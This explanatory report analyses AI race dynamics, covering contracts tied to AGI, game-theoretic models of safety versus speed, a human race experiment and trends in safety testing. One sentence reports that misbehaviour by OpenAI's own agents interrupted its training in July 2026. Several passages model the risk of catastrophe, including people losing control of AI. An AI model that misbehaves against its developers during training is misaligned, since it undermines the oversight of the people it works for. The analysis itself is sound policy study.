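For years, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to want AGI to arrive, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

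OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the test for AGI more definite. Under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

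That incentive ended on 27 April 2026, when the companies amended the agreement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and the published terms support this because they now use only calendar dates.

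Amazon's investment in OpenAI had a similar feature. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes a promise to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares on top of an initial $15 billion. Amazon could buy the shares at any time, but it had to buy the rest if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

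Amazon removed the definition of the milestone from the public copy. GeekWire reported that The Verge and others speculated that the milestone was AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC at the time, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark does not rule out that possibility, because a deal could pay out at AGI without ending there.

By 31 July Amazon had paid the full $50 billion. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the last payment. The second-quarter payment was probably voluntary, because reaching a milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. The last payment may have been voluntary too, or OpenAI may have met the milestone. Either way, OpenAI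 has the money, so this contract no longer gives it a reason to hurry.

### Whether weakly general AI carries a prize

No published contract appears to pay a company for reaching weakly general AI, and the companies' behaviour suggests that they place very little value on being recognised as first. A developer could run its best model through *Montezuma's Revenge* and publish the recording for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train, but none is known to have done so.

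The abilities behind the milestone are worth much more than the title. A model that can learn an unfamiliar game from the screen can probably also learn unfamiliar office software, and customers will pay for that ability. An announcement like OpenAI's welcome to "the AGI era" can also impress investors, even if it has no legal effect.

Companies compete mostly over successive launches, and weakly general AI is one point along the way. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. Pressure to reduce safety effort can persist because each launch brings a new chance to win customers and capital. But a company that loses one round can recover in the next, so the prize in each round is smaller than in a race with a permanent winner.

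### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how a prize can reduce safety even when every team would suffer from a disaster. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

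A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, e, is how much more a team values winning safely than having a rival win safely, so it includes the value of the prize. It can also include distrust, because a team that expects a rival to misuse powerful AI may have a high e even if little money is at stake.

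Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. Accepting defeat would give it (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e to the second team.

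The second team will therefore try to overtake if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if its lead D is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The second team could overtake only by cutting its safety to just below 0.05, for a payoff of about 0.05. Losing gives it (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to s = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

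In this version of the game, the leader always wins but still takes a large risk, because otherwise its rival would find it worthwhile to take an even larger one. A company can therefore lower its safety standards in response to a competitor that never overtakes it.

Sharing the prize would reduce that pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as much as its own profits, an enmity of 0.8 effectively falls to 0.4. In the example above, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The benefit is smaller if the teams care less about the causes.

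### More rivals and more information

In a second version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is xse/μ. The team also adds a risk x of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of x/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the result is complete safety.

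More rivals usually make a race more dangerous. A new rival makes a team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own risk-taking, while the team still gains as much from a small cut in safety.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2.

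| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every column, but it can make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

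The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.2, the risk is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if everything is public. The risk is higher with private information because weak teams take risks even when no rival is close. When everything is public, the leader takes risks only if a rival is close.

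OpenAI and Anthropic made their race more public in late 2026 by publishing figures for unreleased models. In the race model, this openness could raise or lower the risk, and with five teams it would hardly matter at the values in the table. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

The model is useful for showing the direction of each effect, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which few people would say of today's systems. It also converts safety into speed arbitrarily, so nobody can work out whether Anthropic's lead of at most five weeks is a D of 0.02 or 0.2. The two most robust results are that a smaller prize and a longer lead both allow more safety.

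Some of the model's assumptions make the race look more dangerous than it is. The model leaves out customers and courts, and it assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although in practice some of it also makes a product more reliable. Another assumption, that the winner loses everything in a disaster, makes the race look safer than it is. A company whose accident would mostly harm other people has less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

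### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company competing with their partner's to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player earned 2.4 points that round for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, the rewards were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end received a prize of 100 points, and tied players split it.

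Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback in which they would lose everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the risk for a player who always chose Unsafe at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not. They added the 10% group later to test a prediction that lower risks would produce clearer differences.

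The first result is surprising in light of earlier theory. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, study a similar race in which developers tend to copy whoever earns more. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the finish is near, the theory gives three outcomes:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the group.
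- Between about 33% and 78%, the group would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above about 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

By that reckoning, players who faced a 60% risk should have behaved very differently from those who faced 90%.

The experiment's rules may explain this. In a nine-round race where both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 points, barring a setback. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. The leader won the whole prize however small the lead, which made at least a little risk attractive in every group.

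After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices participants made after the first round. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the analysis. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

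The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those in front, not those behind, were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

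People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later. To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a simulation with four kinds of player. Two kinds never changed their choice. The other two started with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. The simulation matched the results best when its players behaved quite randomly, so it supports the explanation only weakly.

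These findings came from searching the data after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. They are also correlations. A player's last move depends on the whole history of the game, so the rival's move may not have caused the response.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A test of that claim would need a comparison group working alone, or one competing for a smaller prize. The experiment is also weak evidence of how much companies would cut safety work. The players risked only their own points, nobody else could get hurt, and each could see exactly what the other had done. A company has a board, lawyers and customers, and it often has to guess how much testing a rival did.

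The experiment offers a plausible account of how safety standards could slip. If companies respond to each other as these players seem to have done, one visible shortcut could lead to another, even if nobody involved likes taking risks. The experiment also suggests that warnings about the size of a risk may change behaviour less than news that a rival is being careful.

### When the market rewards safety

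The experiment left out a penalty that real companies face if customers discover their safety shortcuts. Cimpeanu and colleagues include it by giving customers some chance, in each round of the race, of discovering an unsafe developer's shortcuts and refusing its product. When that chance is zero, their formulas give the same round payoffs as the experiment.

Restoring the penalty makes cutting corners less rewarding. Against a careful rival, a developer earns 2.4 points a round by cutting corners and 1 point by being careful. If there is a 50% chance that customers find out, cutting corners earns only 1.2 points on average. Once the chance exceeds about 58%, being careful earns more, even without counting the risk of disaster.

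However, the penalty works only if the round payoffs matter. When a prize of 100 points is a few rounds away, losing a point or two matters little. When the finish is very distant, a developer depends on what it earns each round, and a reputation for carelessness can ruin it. In long races with low risks, Cimpeanu and colleagues find that developers may even be more cautious than is good for society. A perpetual race over successive products should therefore be safer than a short race for a final prize, provided customers can tell which products are safe.

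Askell and colleagues explain that markets reward safety when companies and customers both know how safe a product is, and when the people who might be harmed are the ones deciding whether to buy it. These conditions often fail in AI. Most buyers cannot inspect an AI model for safety, just as passengers cannot inspect an aeroplane's software, and even the developer may not know why its model behaves as it does.

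Companies may also lack a commercial reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. A government may be satisfied with a facial recognition system it uses to suppress dissent, and the people under surveillance cannot cancel the purchase. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology because a company that paid for safeguards could lose sales to one that did not.

Courts can make a company pay for such harm, but it is often unclear whether the developer, the business that deployed the model or the user is responsible. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a good reason to prevent a $1 billion accident but little additional reason to prevent one that would cost society $10 trillion.

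People who run AI companies may also care about safety for its own sake. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a bad case, and they warn that describing companies this way can encourage them to act that way. Some dangers also hurt the developer directly, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when misbehaviour by its own agents interrupted its training.

### Competition that raises safety investment

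Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer provides a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may damage an agency's reputation by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

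The developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can pay for further safety training with its own data before the agencies compete for customers. More training reduces the cost of accidents, but each additional batch of data reduces it by less.

Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose two agencies sell very similar services (0.9 on Tsoy's 0-to-1 scale of similarity) and each spends 0.50 per booking. If safety training lowers one agency's costs to 0.45, his formulas imply that its profit rises about 40% before it pays for the training, while the other's falls about 16%.

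The two agencies' combined profit rises by only 12%. The first agency would be willing to pay about 65% more for the training than it is worth to the two together, so competition increases safety in this case. The effect is stronger when the agencies' services are more similar, because customers switch more readily.

The developer at the top of the chain has a weaker incentive because it pays for safety training before it negotiates the fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. If training cost $6 million and raised the agencies' profits by $10 million, but the developer could capture only half of that gain through higher fees, the developer would lose $1 million. Tsoy therefore finds that the developer may invest too little to maximize either the industry's profits or the welfare of everyone in the market.

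OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in the developer's position when they sell models to other businesses. They also sell directly to the public, where they bear more of the reputational damage themselves. Tsoy assumes that the developer faces no reputational harm or liability for accidents, although he reports that adding liability leads to a similar case.

Tsoy's model covers common, limited errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. In his model, safety costs money but never delays a product, and there is no prize for arriving first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of safety work is that it slows development, and there are no customers. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of safety work.

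A company under competitive pressure could spend heavily to stop its chatbot from insulting people or inventing refund policies, because customers notice those faults within days. But it could shorten its testing for rare and dangerous abilities, because that testing delays launches and mostly protects people who will never be its customers. Its safety budget could therefore grow every year even as its testing before release got shorter.

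## How much faster rivals go: a model with three companies

Competition can also leave researchers less time to make each generation of models safe. Gan (2026) estimates this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his main example, three competing companies get through a dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit that binds every company at once, the same stretch takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

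The model covers the period from the Automated Coder, when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests for weakly general AI long before this period begins, so Gan's risk figures do not apply to such a system, although companies already face the incentive he studies.

### Compute, capability and danger

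Each company in the model divides its compute among customers, safety research, and capability research, which produces stronger models. In the reference case, customers get 45%, safety research 5% and capability research 50%, the same split as in Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The research share is realistic, since OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. Each company picks one share for capability research and keeps it for the whole stretch. Safety stays at 5%, and customers get the rest.

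Research goes faster with more compute and with better models, because AI helps with the research. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of Gan's capability scale as at the start. Total compute also doubles every six months. At full speed, the first half of the scale therefore takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

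A company that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is smaller than one might expect because the company reaches each later stage with more chips.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, such as people losing control of AI. Gan's formula for it is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it builds up every month. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Both rise as models improve, and safety knowledge lowers both. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

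Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. At full speed, three quarters of that cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to each model. At the 50% research share, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, about 0.083 or 8.3%, the value of a month, V. If all three companies took that month, the probability of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative and there would be no reason to slow down.

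### The condition for one more month of delay

A company's payoff in the model is the chance that everyone avoids catastrophe, multiplied by e^(−rT) × (Πp + B). The symbols mean the following:

- T is the month in which the company reaches the end of the stretch.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the company values a payoff that comes one month later.
- B is the value that each company keeps if there is no catastrophe.
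- Π is the prize, which only one company wins, and p is the company's chance of winning it.

The chance p of winning the prize depends on when each company arrives. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards an early arrival. At κ = 0 every company has the same chance, and at a very high κ the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 7.5% a month, which gives a company that arrives a year before two tied rivals a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A lead of five weeks, the most that Anthropic had over OpenAI in December 2026, would raise the 33% to only about 35%.

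Suppose N identical companies are racing and one of them considers arriving a month later. Its own models account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers cumulative hazard by V/N. The company loses r through discounting, and its chance at the prize drops by κp(1 − p), which is κ(N − 1)/N² when each company starts with a 1/N chance. Multiplying that drop by Π and dividing by the company's expected value, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake.

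The company accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Racing companies keep their research share at the level where one more month of delay is worth that much.

Under a common rule, all the companies delay together. They count the whole of V, and nobody's chance at the prize changes, so they wait if V ≥ r, where r is 0.25% a month. A racing company will wait only for a cut in hazard 33 times as large. Of the 8-percentage-point difference, 0.5 points arise because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

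### What the model predicts

| Case | Research share of compute | Length of the stretch | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
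| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

Putting the results back into the payoff formula gives each company an expected payoff more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, because the company is far more likely to survive to collect it. The rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, so it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

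The 69-month figure depends on compute continuing to double every six months for almost six years, a nearly 3,000-fold increase. By the end, 0.06% of a company's compute would be more than all the compute it had at the start. Investors would have to keep paying for new chips while the models improved very slowly for years. The row with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what a rule might achieve, and its 47% is still a large improvement on 75%.

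Gan also asks how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize. If speed no longer affected the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap with the common rule. But if each company first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the probability would fall to 33%, and then removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%. They differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

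### More companies, faster race

Adding a company raises the bar for delay because each company is then responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. If the prize is three times the value that each company keeps, the bar is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

This calculation assumes that a new company leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged if everyone keeps the same research share. Gan also tries assuming that each new company adds its own full hazard. In that case, the bar peaks at three companies, and each company may do slightly less research as more join. Total risk still rises from one company to five in his examples, because something could go wrong at more companies.

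*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make a race more dangerous, but its model works differently from Gan's. In Gan's model, each company has its own chips, so a new company adds to the total. Here, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. The companies also choose how much to spend on safety, which Gan's cannot do, so this model is better evidence that competition directly reduces safety investment.

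They also find a critical number of companies, above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda gave the reason in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to develop it.

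Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but if there are fewer companies than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three leading developers.

The effect of adding companies differs between models. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make a race less reckless. In that model, all players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are stable. Extra teams also lower the risk in some cases of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Most of these models support the worry that a crowded race is riskier, but the size of the effect depends heavily on their assumptions. Gan's figures, which rise from 53% to 75% when a third company joins, are much too precise to use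 in deciding whether to allow a merger.

### One company slowing down alone

If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

| Research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
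|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 61%, so the rivals' response accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

As a result, the company arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth even after allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's more than doubles. A company that answers to shareholders would struggle to justify that. Even if all three companies promised to keep to 0.06%, each would gain by breaking the promise.

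Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on Π/B. They slow down too if it is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In his main example both sides equal three, so with a slightly smaller prize, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

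According to Gan, the race would slow without a rule on speed if every company immediately published all its capability findings. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would make every company's models more dangerous, including its own. The companies would then choose the same average research share as under the common rule. Real releases fall well short of this because companies publish late and keep some of their research private. Gan also doesn't account for the findings reaching foreign rivals.

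### More safety work without a speed limit

Requiring every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, a fivefold increase, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort under a common rule on research shares, the probability is 4.1%.

One reason is that companies speed up. When they know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger, so they raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Interpolating between Gan's other results suggests that the risk would be about 46% if they had stayed at 50%, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain. The other reason is that safety compute has diminishing returns. With five times as much, researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast.

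Gan's model probably exaggerates the speed-up. Its companies divide all their compute between safety and research, 25% to 75% here and 5% to 95% in the four-company race, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because revenue from customers does not enter their payoff. OpenAI and Anthropic need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would stop well short of shutting off their products.

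Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests minimums of 25% for safety and 70% for outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, so companies could not respond to the extra safety work by speeding up.

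### Where the numbers come from

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 18 months and the three companies. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain about the speed of this stretch and the difficulty of making AI safe, and gave the figures "for the sake of example". It also guessed that strict government limits on risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan used that guess to set how productive safety research is in his model. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the same reduction, and the model's entire benefit from delay depends on that assumption.

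The racing speed is also an input. Gan assumed that competing companies would put 50% of their compute into research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. At 50% the value of a month is 8.3%, and discounting and the shared danger explain only 0.75%, so he attributed the rest to the prize. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether the prize is the real reason companies move fast. Nobody has measured κ, and halving it would lower the risk in the race from 75% to 49%.

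Gan also holds safety effort fixed because serving customers earns the companies nothing in the model, so they would otherwise move all the compute they use for customers into safety research. His results therefore show how competition reduces the time available for safety work, but not whether it reduces the share of compute that goes to safety.

As a check, Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He considers this cautious because one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25% without assuming a full-speed race. The bar for delay falls to 1.7% a month, 6.9 times the bar under a common rule. The common rule cuts research to 0.72% and the risk to 3.8%, so competition adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest explains 69% of that gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average. Competition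 still makes the race much faster, but the prize is no longer clearly the main reason.

Under some assumptions, no value of κ makes 50% research the companies' best choice:

- The stretch takes less than about 13 months at full speed.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49%, which means that safety research is less productive.
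- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having models in use and the rest from training new ones.

These limits matter because plausible forecasts fall outside them. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the length of the stretch range from 9 to 18 months. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance should be higher in a full-speed race.

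The companies still race when the calibration fails. In a nine-month stretch, each month with a given model is so dangerous that hurrying removes a lot of exposure. If Gan keeps κ at 7.5%, the companies then put 95% of their compute into research. When the chance of catastrophe is below 11.8%, discounting and the shared danger are enough to make companies put more than 50% of their compute into research, even without a prize. For people who think the risk is that low, the case for a common rule has to rest on something other than the size of the prize.

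### Companies that can respond to each other

The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and never react to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time, and find that the companies can sometimes restrain each other without a government rule.

In this model, safety improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger until the best model gets ahead of safety, and then the danger grows with the distance. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Pacing means that both companies advance exactly as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarizes how dangerous it is to race forever:

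- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, because racing together pays better than pacing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both companies always go at top speed cannot.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one example, a company with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing against a determined rival and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. This difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

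Pacing can last at this level of danger because each company knows that if it breaks away, its rival will start racing too. This is the main challenge to Gan's conclusion that voluntary promises on speed would fail. The companies in his model have no way to punish a broken promise. The threat of a race works only if companies can see when a rival has sped up.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company that secretly races through a delay of length L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Suppose the hazard is constant once capability passes safety, and the other figures are as above, with a discount rate of 3. Their formula then gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about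 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is sustainable with any delay.

The model's units do not correspond to months, so it cannot show whether the two-to-three-month lag between internal and public models at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 is too long. It implies that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would make restraint easier to sustain, and that companies could benefit from giving them that access.

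Hidden progress matters even more when a company cannot restart after stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies this situation with a separate model. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because a company that stops first could fall far behind before its rival notices and stops too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

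The outcome in this model also depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational companies will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and detecting a rival's stop faster can initially make things worse. Each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop, since it loses less by waiting when the news arrives sooner. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is so fast that a company can count on its rival to notice and follow almost immediately.

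## What has happened to safety testing and safety budgets

OpenAI's testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but in 2025 some had only days to examine its successors. In 2026 the company ran many more tests, slowed one launch and cancelled another because of safety concerns. Competition probably explains much of the earlier loss of testing time, but it explains the 2026 changes less well.

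### Five ways to measure testing

News reports usually measure testing in calendar time, which is a poor guide because a developer can put more people or computers on the job. Four other measures matter as well:

- **Staff and compute:** how much work the company fits into the time.
- **Depth:** how hard the testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. A tester who retrains a model on biology data, as a determined attacker might, learns more than one who only asks it about weapons.
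- **Version:** whether the testers get the model that the company releases. Training often continues during testing and can change how a model behaves.
- **Publication:** when the safety report comes out. Developers call these reports system cards or model cards, and outsiders can make most use of one that arrives with the model.

A company can finish safety testing much sooner without running fewer tests. Suppose it has 2,000 test conversations, and a person needs half an hour to hold and grade each one. That is 1,000 hours of work, or five weeks for a team of five. Software that handles 500 conversations at once, at the same speed, would finish in two hours.

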